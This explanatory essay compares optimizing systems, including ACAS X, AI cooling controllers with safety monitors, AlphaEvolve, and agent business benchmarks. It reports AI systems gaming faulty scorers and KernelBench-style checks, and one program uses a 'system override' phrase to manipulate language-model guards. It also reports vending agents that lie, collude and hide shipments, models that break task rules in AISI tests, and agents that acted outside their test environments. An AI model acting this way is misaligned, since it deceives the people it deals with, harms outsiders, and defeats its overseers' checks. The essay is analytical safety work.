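The proofs assume that the pilot follows the advice within a set time, normally five seconds, and with at least a set acceleration. They also assume that ACAS X has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. The comparison covers only the main table, not the later adjustments for nearby ground or for coordination with another aircraft's system.

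Some of these assumptions fail when a collision is most likely, for instance when the other pilot also reacts. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs to cases where the two pilots decide independently. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort and presents a method that generates the safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the original proof for an equivalent version of the safety condition, but the conclusion still depends on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts.

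The optimizer also relies on assumptions about how pilots respond. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that advice tuned to one fixed response can become less safe when pilots deviate from it. A policy optimized on the assumption that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to react would give no advice in the last five seconds before a collision, when advice might still save a pilot who reacts faster. The ACAS X designers therefore gave the optimizer a wide range of possible delays.

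Limits on a controller's actions can also lead to deaths. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, worked as designed, but an altitude limit stopped it from telling the crew how to manoeuvre. The NTSB mainly blamed the design of the helicopter route and poor safety oversight. It also found that a system using aircraft's broadcast positions could have given the crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision.

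AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says investigators believed that versions of ACAS X could have significantly reduced the risk. But ACAS X also has altitude limits. Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, asked 12 pilots about lowering them from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure. Setting the right limit requires weighing collisions the system would miss against advice that would distract pilots close to the ground, and searching within the existing limit could not have revealed that it was too high.

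### How the cooling controller works

In 2016, Google began using software that recommended cooling settings for staff to apply. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and asked whether the software could make the savings without them. Google then let it control the equipment directly. This is a clear example of the pressure to turn tools into agents that Gwern Branwen described.

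Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the AI picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use among those within the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the choice against a second set of limits before acting on it. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically returns to a neutral state. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time, and the ordinary rule-based controller takes over smoothly.

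In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a similar system in much more detail. They tested it at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It had 12 settings, each with a fixed range. For example, the chilled water had to be between 40 and 52°F, and one to three pumps could run. Ten neural networks, retrained every day, predicted energy use and 24 other quantities, such as water temperatures, for the next 15 minutes.

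Let $\mu_E(a)$ be the average predicted energy use for settings $a$, and $\sigma_E(a)$ how much the ten networks disagree about it. For each quantity $j$ with an upper limit $u_j$, let $\mu_j(a)$ and $\sigma_j(a)$ be the corresponding figures. The controller compares up to 100,000 permitted combinations and normally solves

$$\text{minimize }\mu_E(a)+\sigma_E(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mu_j(a)+\sigma_j(a)\le u_j\ \text{ for every } j.$$

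If one combination has a predicted use of 480 kW with a disagreement of 40, and another 500 kW with a disagreement of 10, the controller picks the second because it penalises disagreement. Disagreement among the networks is often a sign that the predicted use is too low, which is the kind of error a hard search favours. But the penalty doesn't help when all ten networks make the same mistake.

In early versions of the model, the networks all learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's demand while ignoring the controller's settings, because the old controller had rarely varied them. Their predictions matched the records well but were useless for choosing settings. The engineers caught this by testing whether the predictions changed sensibly when they varied one setting, such as the number of chillers.

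The controller also had 59 limits on its settings, which it could always obey. The 24 limits on temperatures and other results held only if the predictions were right. Building managers could easily recognize a bad situation but struggled to list every rule in advance, much like the UPS drivers with their unwritten rules. Some of the rules they wrote contradicted each other and left no permitted settings. When that happened, the system handed control back to the ordinary controller.

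One of its successes shows how a learned controller can work around a sensor. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a sensor in the main pipe. A chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to bring the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction for poor calibration, which it is if the chiller's sensor is the faulty one. But if the main sensor were reading too low, the controller would do the same thing, and the water would be too warm even though the readings satisfied every limit.

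### Measured savings

Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving in Google's data centres grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. These percentages compare energy use per unit of cooling with the sites' past performance, so other improvements at the sites could account for part of the saving. The better-known 40% figure, for the earlier recommendation system, has drawn criticism for a lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

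The building trials are stronger evidence. For three months at each site, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI and the ordinary controller, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building, and kept within the limits about as often as the ordinary controller. Engineers had already tuned the ordinary controller, so a typical building might save more. The savings were smaller on hot, busy days, when the equipment ran near full capacity and there were fewer workable settings to choose from. Both trials ran in milder weather between seasons, so the savings over a whole year are uncertain.

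Evidence from everyday use is growing slowly. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 deployment by Zhan and colleagues that saved 14–21% in a working data centre. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (September 2026) concludes that evidence from deployments hasn't kept pace with the algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the building trials as two experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Three months at two sites is also too short to learn much about rare failures.

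### Why checking every situation stops working

The ACAS X comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores, processing roughly 940,000 grid points a second. It was possible because the table has only seven variables. A system with $d$ variables that can each take $m$ values has $m^d$ combinations. With 20 values per variable, the same computers would need the following times to check every combination:

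| Variables | Combinations | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3 seconds |
| 7 | 1.3 billion | 23 minutes |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 126 days |
| 12 | 4,100 trillion | 138 years |
| 50 | about $10^{65}$ | about $10^{51}$ years |

The building controller used 50 measurements. Even if each could only be "high" or "low", checking all $2^{50}$ combinations would take 38 years. If each measurement could take 20 values, every added measurement would multiply the work by 20, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only two more in the same time.

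The number of possible actions grows in the same way. Seven of the building controller's 12 settings are continuous, and the other five have three or four options each. With only four values for each continuous setting, there are $4^7\times4\times3\times3\times3\times4$, or about seven million, combinations. With 20 values, there are about 553 billion. The controller can't compare that many in the minute it has to decide, so it searches a sample and picks the best action it finds, which is not proven to be the best overall.

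Checking every grid point can still miss errors between them. ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points, and Jeannin and colleagues show that this can produce advice that is best at none of those points. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. A has the highest score at the first point and B at the second, but halfway between them A and B both score 5 and C still scores 6, so ACAS X chooses C. If C is unsafe there, checking only the highest-scoring advisory at each point wouldn't reveal it. Halving the distance between points would narrow such gaps, but would multiply the number of points to check by 128 with seven variables and by about $10^{15}$ with 50.

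Proofs can avoid this growth when the physics is simple. The safe regions for ACAS X cover infinitely many positions because a few equations describe how the aircraft move. Luo and colleagues had no comparable equations, or even a good simulator, for a cooling plant whose pipes gradually clog and whose sensors drift.

### Checking each action as it happens

An alternative is to check only the situation the system is in. Let $S$ be the set of situations from which a trusted backup controller can always keep the system within its limits. A monitor lets the main controller take an action only if every situation that could follow is also in $S$. Otherwise the backup takes over. A system that starts in $S$ therefore stays in $S$, however complicated or badly trained the main controller is. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a backup of this kind for advanced AI.

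Suppose a server room must stay below 32°C. One of the AI's proposed settings could warm the room by at most 2°C before the next check, and the room could warm by another 1°C before the backup cooling took effect. The monitor can therefore allow that setting only when the room is below 29°C. The optimizer can't use up this 3°C margin, because the monitor enforces it separately. The guarantee still depends on those figures being right. If a fan failed and the room could warm by 4°C between checks, it might reach 34°C.

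Jeannin and colleagues proposed using their safe regions in a monitor that would replace any ACAS X advice that fell outside them. They also considered changing the original optimization to include a large penalty for unsafe advice, but noted that someone would have to choose its size. Some evidence from cooling suggests that the separate check works better. The September 2026 survey reports that a controller trained first to imitate existing control, with a separate step to correct its actions, broke temperature limits much less often than one that relied on penalties in its score. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues go further by building a verified controller that chooses among sequences of actions and guarantees, within its model, that it can always continue safely.

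How much a backup can do depends on how fast the system moves and whether it has a safe state to return to.

| Feature | ACAS X | Cooling controller in the building trials |
|---|---|---|
| State space | 7 variables, 649 billion grid points | 50 measurements, too many combinations to check |
| Outputs | 16 advisories, plus two special messages | 12 settings with fixed ranges |
| Reach | One aircraft's vertical speed, through its pilot | Chillers, towers and pumps at one site, directly |
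| Speed | New advice every second | New settings every five minutes |
| Learning during use | None, the table is fixed | Retrained every day |
| Return to ordinary control | Impossible once the aircraft are too close | Possible at any time |

The cooling controller looks more worrying on most rows. It has a far larger state space, acts without a person in between and keeps changing. But a bad setting usually wastes some energy or makes a building uncomfortable for a few minutes, and the old controller can then correct the problem. This allowed Luo and colleagues to have the AI try an uncertain but promising setting 5% of the time and learn from the results. Nobody would allow ACAS X to experiment this way with passengers on board. In at least 11 billion of the situations that Jeannin and colleagues checked, no available advisory met even their more lenient safety condition, so a backup that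 took over at that point might already be too late.

Unlike a route planner, which is protected by stopping after one plan, both systems keep running, but neither has much reason to resist its operators. The ACAS X table doesn't include the people who maintain it, and the cooling controller is scored only on energy use over the next 15 minutes. Once the AI had lost control of a building, it couldn't regain it until a person at Trane, the company that ran the building's control system, flipped a switch.

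The safety margins are less secure than the switch. Gamble and Gao say that Google kept its controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each widening would probably save energy immediately, but any loss of safety might not show until a pump failed on a hot day.

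## General AI agents given narrow tasks

The cooling controller in the building trials could change only 12 settings. A company can now give a similar job to a general AI agent, a language model that writes code, sends messages and operates other software to reach a goal. The job may be just as narrow, but the agent has information about much more than cooling and can often act on it.

When an agent scores well by defeating the purpose of its task, the remedy depends on the cause. If the checker gives bad work a high score, the remedy is a better test. If the agent has permission to do more than the task needs, the remedy is to give it fewer permissions. If the model is inclined to cheat where another model in the same position wouldn't, the remedy is to use a different model.

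### A formula for Google's job scheduler

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a collection of programs, has language models modify some of the better ones, runs the results and keeps those that score well. One of its tasks was to help decide which machine in a data centre should run each new computing job. A machine with no processor capacity left can't take another job even if half its memory is free, so the objective was to assign jobs in a way that left fewer resources stranded like this.

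AlphaEvolve had to write a function that rates a machine for a given job. If the job would take a share $c$ of the machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the winning function was

$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 160 GB free, the shares are 0.8 and 0.1 and the score is about −9. The second machine would end up with one free core and 144 GB that few jobs could use, so the formula ranks the first machine higher.

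The system's technical paper, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that Google scored candidate formulas in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the winner on recent data that the search hadn't used. Google's existing scheduler, Borg, first identifies the machines that can run a job, and the formula only ranks those. A bad formula could waste capacity, but it couldn't put a job on a machine without room for it. Google now uses the formula in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

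The language models could propose any code, but Google deployed only a few lines that return a number. Engineers can read these lines, which is one reason Google preferred this approach to a neural network trained by trial and error. The system stayed narrow because of the limits on what it could pass to Borg, not because of the task description, which would have been equally narrow if Google had let an agent move the jobs itself.

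Two other projects in the same paper show that AlphaEvolve's work needed more checking when it had more freedom. In one, AlphaEvolve could change only how a large matrix multiplication was split into blocks, which can't alter the answer. The calculation ran 23% faster on average, and training Google's Gemini models took 1% less time. In the other, AlphaEvolve could rewrite the low-level instructions of a different calculation, so a mistake could produce wrong answers. Google compared every version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version, which ran 32% faster, was correct for all inputs.

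### Loopholes in the scoring code

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several. The researchers observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in their scoring code instead of solving the problem.

In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with a shifted copy of itself. It could propose any function, and the scorer estimated the overlap numerically. AlphaEvolve always settled on a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate and got an impossibly high score. The same thing can happen with a simpler scorer that estimates the area under a curve by averaging its height at ten points. A curve with a very thin spike of height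 1 at each of those points has almost no area but scores 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the true answer to the overlap problem can't exceed 0.411, so any score above that is clearly false. A company scoring software or delivery plans usually has no proven limit to check its scores against.

Georgiev and colleagues say that next time they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The overlap of such a function can be calculated exactly, which leaves no numerical error to exploit. In another problem, they looked for the largest object that can get round two corners of a corridor, and made sure that any error would lower a candidate's score. The scorer counted only the parts of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, a little below their best estimate of 1.84.

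A score can also mislead without being exploited. Researchers using AlphaEvolve on a tiling problem wanted a method that worked on square grids of every size, but they scored its programs only on sizes that are perfect squares, which account for 45 of the sizes up to 2,025. AlphaEvolve found the best tilings for those sizes, but one of its programs performed inconsistently on the others.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) argues that once the checker is correct, the code that proposes answers can be left unrestricted. This is true of the answers, but the checker examines only what a program returns. It does not protect against what the program does while running, which matters if the program can reach other files or a network.

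Checkers are even weaker when they are language models. Georgiev and colleagues invented a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors hiding prizes of $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve's programs could ask the guards two yes/no questions before opening a door, and their score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that would logically guarantee $110, but they earned only $83 on average because the guards couldn't follow them. After some honest rewording, it proposed in its notes that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The winning program told the guard that a system override required it to answer truthfully, and earned $110 every time.

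This is directed exploitation, because the program relied on the guards being language models, which isn't part of the puzzle. The checker also pushed the search towards this exploit by marking down a correct solution. In a related game, where a program had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model, the best programs tricked the model into revealing the function. The researchers stopped this by allowing the model to reply only "yes" or "no". The same system with the same goal then had to play properly, although the model's answers were often wrong.

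Faults in a checker can also produce impressive results that aren't real. In February 2025, Sakana AI said its system made code for graphics chips 10 to 100 times faster. The system could write any chip code, its objective was to shorten the running time, and a checker tested whether the new code gave the right output. Outside analysts couldn't reproduce the speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

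Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for this kind of code, lists several such tricks. In one, the submitted program does nothing, and the test reads its "output" from memory the program shares with the reference program. If the real calculation takes 10 milliseconds and the empty program takes 0.1, the scorer reports a hundredfold speed-up. Other submissions call an existing library instead of providing new code, or include new code that never runs.

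Mild optimization would only partly help. If one candidate program in 1,000 exploits such a fault and outscores all the programs that don't, a hard optimizer always returns it, while a 0.01-quantilizer returns it 10% of the time. A firm that needs working code would do better to repair the test, as the Stanford team did, and then take the fastest program that passes.

### A year with a vending machine

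Running a business involves a much wider range of actions than writing a function, and many of them affect other people. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests agents on this by having them run simulated vending machines. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the test to find out whether agents could stay coherent over long periods. It also measures whether they can acquire capital, which they would need in many scenarios of dangerous AI. The better models of the time usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule.

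In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the instructions stress profit and give the agent full authority to act without asking anyone. Lying lowers the score only if it loses the agent sales or supplies. In a separate competition, several agents run machines at the same location.

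The balances below are averages for models running alone, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The account of Opus 5's conduct comes from Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

| Model | Balance after a year | Reported conduct |
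|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Broke 11 agreements with competitors, lied to suppliers, ignored valid refund complaints |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 all deceived suppliers, but none of them colluded on prices. GPT-6 Sol won three of their four competitive games, so a model can lead this test without colluding.

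Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,182 for Opus 5 running alone, with no competitors to make deals with, so the figure can't show that breaking agreements made money. Retail Systems gives the same figure for a competition that it says Opus 5 won "only by repeatedly lying and breaking deals". Opus 5's rivals in the competition, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, broke far fewer agreements, though GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

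An instruction to maximize profit probably encourages this behaviour. Wording can change what a system looks for. In one of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve found a much better construction once Georgiev and colleagues told it that one was possible. But the prompt doesn't fully explain the vending results, because models given the same task behave differently. The news site Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel, raised the price of bottled water to $3 and sent competitors to expensive suppliers. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the three Claude models before Opus 4.8 had variously formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often.

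The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. These comparisons change the model and keep the task the same, so they are good evidence that dispositions matter. They don't measure the effect of the prompt, which would require having the same model run the machine with and without, say, a rule against lying.

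Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7. Its honesty may have reduced its earnings, but Andon Labs found another possible cause. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often and may have lost useful details.

Models may also know they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th. It recalled details from the benchmark's paper and took supplier failures and customer complaints for traps. It placed small orders and so missed wholesale prices. A model that thinks its suppliers are simulated might also lie to them more freely than it would to real people, so the rates of dishonesty in these simulations may overstate or understate those in real businesses.

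### Do stronger models cheat more?

In the vending tests, newer models didn't consistently behave better or worse. Claude's conduct improved with Opus 4.8, then worsened with Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors. The newer GPT-6 Sol didn't collude, although it earned about 50% more when running alone. The two OpenAI models faced different competitors, so this comparison is rough. How a developer trains a model probably affects its conduct more than the model's general ability does.

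Even a low rate of cheating can become a problem when a company runs an agent many times and keeps the highest-scoring result. If a faulty checker scores every cheating run above every honest one, and the agent cheats in a fraction $r$ of independent runs, then the highest-scoring of $n$ runs is a cheat with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. Three hypothetical agents illustrate the effect.

| Runs with cheating | Best of 10 is a cheat | Best of 100 is a cheat |
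|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Choosing the best of 100 runs is hard optimization, and it largely cancels the advantage of a well-behaved model unless the company also fixes the checker. Real rates of cheating will vary with the task, since some tasks offer no opportunity to cheat.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. An automated monitor checked each agent's reasoning and actions, and because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm the cheating that its tool detected, but warns that the tool may have missed cases. One form of cheating NIST describes is finding information about the solution that the agent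 wouldn't have in the real situation.

Every leading model AISI tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. A rule in the instructions is therefore much weaker than a limit that the surrounding software enforces, such as Borg's check on free capacity, which works whatever the formula's author intended.

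AISI also warns that harm could grow with capability even if the cheating rate stays the same, because a stronger model may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. This concern is more convincing than the concern that cheating will generally increase, though it is only a prediction. If cheating becomes harder to detect, a low measured rate may partly reflect better concealment.

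Agents have also acted outside test environments that their developers wrongly believed to be closed. An agent may therefore be able to take actions that a risk assessment does not list as permitted.

Dispositions explain much of the difference between models facing the same tests, but the checker and the model's permissions determine how much damage a bad disposition can do. A model that cheats in most runs could do little harm by submitting ranking formulas to Borg, because Google would test them on fresh data. But a model with authority to change a power grid's protective settings could do a lot of harm even if it cheated in only 1% of runs.

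### Agents in grids, warehouses and shops

In some of the clearest operational uses of AI agents in 2026, the agent writes software that a company then runs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes work on the full version of the power dispatch problem, which includes the voltages that the simplified version leaves out. A neural network can predict a solution quickly, but only 14% of its solutions originally stayed within all the limits. With changes that AlphaEvolve found, over 88% did. AlphaEvolve didn't operate a grid, and an operator using the network would still need a separate check to catch the remaining failures, which could be almost one in eight solutions.

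FM Logistic uses code from AlphaEvolve to route workers on electric trucks through a Polish warehouse. The objective was to minimize the distance traveled per item picked (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026, *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale*). The scorer deducted points for overloading a truck, missing an order, assigning a box twice, neglecting older orders or taking too long to calculate. AlphaEvolve could rewrite the existing routing program, but the new program still only sets which items workers collect and in what order.

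The new program improved routing efficiency by 10.4%, which should save more than 15,000 km of travel a year. It starts routes in areas where many items are close together, and returns orders to the common pool if they don't fit a route well. Staff can read and change its rules. Klimowicz works for FM Logistic and Nawalgaria for Google, so both have an interest in a good result. The scorer used only 60 tours, from little more than an hour of work, so a search that tests thousands of programs could find one that works well on those tours but not on others. The listed penalties don't include worker fatigue. The company says the change improved working conditions, but it also expects the same team to handle more orders.

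AlphaEvolve reduced the error in the retailer Coolblue's demand forecasts by more than 5%, according to Google Cloud. The score included a strict penalty for forecasting too little demand, which gives spare stock a value that a plain accuracy measure would ignore. The penalty resembles Air France's delay costs in this respect.

Andon Labs has put agents in charge of real businesses. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company gave an agent a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a café in Stockholm. In a later test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each and $1,000 per business.

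In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had to think of something to sell and make a profit from it. They could use a bank account, a debit card, online payments, a website and email, and they could start further agents. They had to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours, and they couldn't contact strangers to sell to them. All 15 businesses lost money. One that printed same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

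GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept some websites' terms of service. The ranking used average profit, so an agent that spent nothing over those 77 hours would have beaten all three.

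## Which features of a domain make full optimization tolerable

Each business in Andon Labs' last test started with $1,000, which capped most of what an agent's bad decisions could cost. That cap limited actuation scope, which is how much of the world an optimizer's outputs can change directly, how fast and how reversibly. The cases also differ in the size of the state space (the set of all situations the system can be in) and in human coupling (how much people's behaviour affects the outcome and changes in response to the optimizer).

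| Case | Searched over | State space | Human coupling | Actuation scope | Reversal | What went wrong | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPS routes | Orders of stops | Over $10^{262}$ orders | Drivers follow or adapt the route | One van for a day | Next day | First version ignored unwritten rules | None beyond testing |
| Thin-walled panels | Shapes | A few dimensions | None | One structure | Only before building | Two kinds of buckling interacted | Costly fragility, in tests |
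| Ohio grid, 2003 | Dispatch schedules | Thousands of lines | Operators have 30 minutes to react | A region, in seconds | Impossible once a cascade starts | Trees and stalled alarms | Outsiders, though dispatch didn't start it |
| Spanish grid, 2025 | Schedules ranked by price | A national grid | Station owners can fall short | A country, in seconds | Impossible once a cascade starts | Voltage surge | Outsiders |
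| IndiGo rosters | Crew schedules | Very large | Pilots tire or fall ill | One airline, over days | Days to weeks | Too few spare crews | Costly fragility, outsiders |
| Just-in-time stock | Order sizes, often without a solver | Thousands of parts | Suppliers and rivals react | Factories, over weeks | Weeks to months | Missing parts | Costly fragility, outsiders |
| California auction | Generator schedules | Very large | Bidders study the rules | Hourly output and payments | Money partly recoverable | Misleading bids | Outsiders |
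| German petrol | Pricing policies | Unknown | Drivers and rivals respond | One station's prices | Immediate | Margins rose | Outsiders |
| ACAS X | A table of advice | 649 billion grid points | Pilots may react late | One aircraft, in seconds | Often impossible | Some unsafe advice, found by checking | None reported |
| Building cooling | Equipment settings | 50 measurements | Low | One site, every five minutes | Minutes | Early networks ignored the settings | None reported |
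| Google job scheduling | Programs | Any short program | None | All data centres, through a ranking | Any time | Nothing reported | None reported |
| Vending agents | Emails, orders and prices | Open-ended | Suppliers, customers and rivals respond | A simulated business | Any time | Lying and price-fixing | Outsiders, simulated |

Twelve such different cases can't separate the effects of the three features statistically, and most of the cases became well known because of a failure or a success. The software didn't stop its operators from correcting it in any of the cases. The AI agents that acted outside their test environments came closer to doing so, and they could run programs they had written themselves.

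### State-space size

For an operator, the most useful measure of a state space is how long it would take to check every situation. This was about eight days for ACAS X and would be decades for the cooling controller. If a full check is impossible, an error can stay hidden until the optimizer's search finds it.

A wider choice of outputs also gives a hard search more chances to find one that an error makes look better than it is, but the largest error can grow slowly. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, going from 12 stops to 150 multiplies the number of routes by about $10^{254}$ and the largest error by only about six. The largest error grows much faster if the errors have a heavy tail.

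Whether full optimization is tolerable depends more on the kind of output than on the number of possible outputs. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large space is bound to contain adversarial strategies if it is "sufficiently rich". The space of programs is rich in this sense, unlike the space of schedules. One test of richness is whether a computer could execute the output or a person could follow it as instructions for almost any kind of work.

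The size of a domain is a poor guide to whether full optimization is tolerable, because a small domain can be dangerous and a very large one fairly safe. The city with two power lines only has to decide how much electricity to import, yet its cheapest plan leads to a blackout when one line fails. By contrast, if AlphaEvolve looks for a mathematical function made of 50 steps, each with one of 1,000 possible heights, there are $10^{150}$ possible functions. In a real search for functions, AlphaEvolve exploited an error in the scoring code, but this only produced an impossible score and lost the researchers some time. A list of 50 numbers changes nothing until somebody uses it. The programs that produce the list can change things while they run, so the researchers still need to run them on a computer that can't reach anything important.

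### Human coupling

Machine-learning researchers have a measure of how strongly people respond to a model. *Performative Prediction* (2023) writes $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the pattern of data that appears once somebody deploys a model with settings $\theta$. The response has sensitivity $\varepsilon$ if, for any two settings,

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert,$$

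where $W_1$ measures how far one pattern has to shift to become the other. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, people behave the same whatever the model does.

For example, suppose navigation software forecasts the travel time on a road. A longer forecast sends more drivers elsewhere, which shortens the trip. If the forecast is $\theta$ minutes, the trip takes $40-\varepsilon\theta$ minutes, and each week the software uses last week's actual travel time as its new forecast. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a first forecast of 20 is followed by 30, 25 and 27.5, and the forecasts settle at about 26.7. With $\varepsilon=1.2$, the forecasts are 20, 16, 20.8, 15.0 and 22.0, and the errors keep growing even though every update fits the latest data perfectly.

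*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a forecast performatively stable if it stays the best one for the data it produces. A stable forecast can still leave people badly off. For example, two petrol sellers whose software ignores the competitor can both charge the price that colluding sellers would choose, and that price will keep looking best in their data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) treats stability and optimality as separate targets for this reason. It also classifies problems by how much the designer knows about how people respond.

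The basic measure also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way. JPMorgan's traders in California broke that assumption by testing the market software, learning from it and changing their bids after each new rule. A firm can measure simple responses by varying the software's output at random, as Gap did with shifts at 28 shops, but a short trial won't show what people will learn in a year.

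UPS is the clearest case against treating human coupling as a danger in itself. Its drivers affect every route, and they knew about school closing times and badly loaded vans that were missing from the model. They could notice a bad route and had nothing to gain from making it worse. People make an optimizer safer when they can refuse its output and suffer from its mistakes. The risk comes from people who benefit from the mistakes, and from people who are harmed by them but can't refuse the output.

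### Actuation scope

A rough measure of actuation scope is how much an output can cost before somebody undoes it:

$$\text{exposure}=\text{loss per hour}\times(\text{hours to notice}+\text{hours to reverse}).$$

If a bad route wastes £50 an hour, the dispatcher hears about it after three hours, and a new route takes another hour to arrange, the exposure is £200. A blackout in the two-line city costs $1.8 million an hour. Everyone notices at once, but the power is off for five hours, so the exposure is $9 million. An investment plan built on contracts that nobody can cancel cannot be reversed, so its exposure is the full amount those contracts can lose.

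Actuation scope measures what the software can do in its job, which is different from its general ability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by generality, from those specialized in one task to those that can move between domains. A very general agent has little actuation scope if it can only submit a ranking formula, though it may find more uses for each permission it has than a specialized program would.

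IndiGo is evidence against relying on limited actuation scope, because time to correct a plan helps only if someone uses it. A roster has no effect until crews follow it, and managers can read it weeks ahead. IndiGo also had 22 months between the announcement of the new duty rules and their last phase, but it still cancelled 2,507 flights in three days. Google's scheduling formula is tolerable despite its wide scope. It affects every Google data centre, but Borg separately checks that each machine has room for the job.

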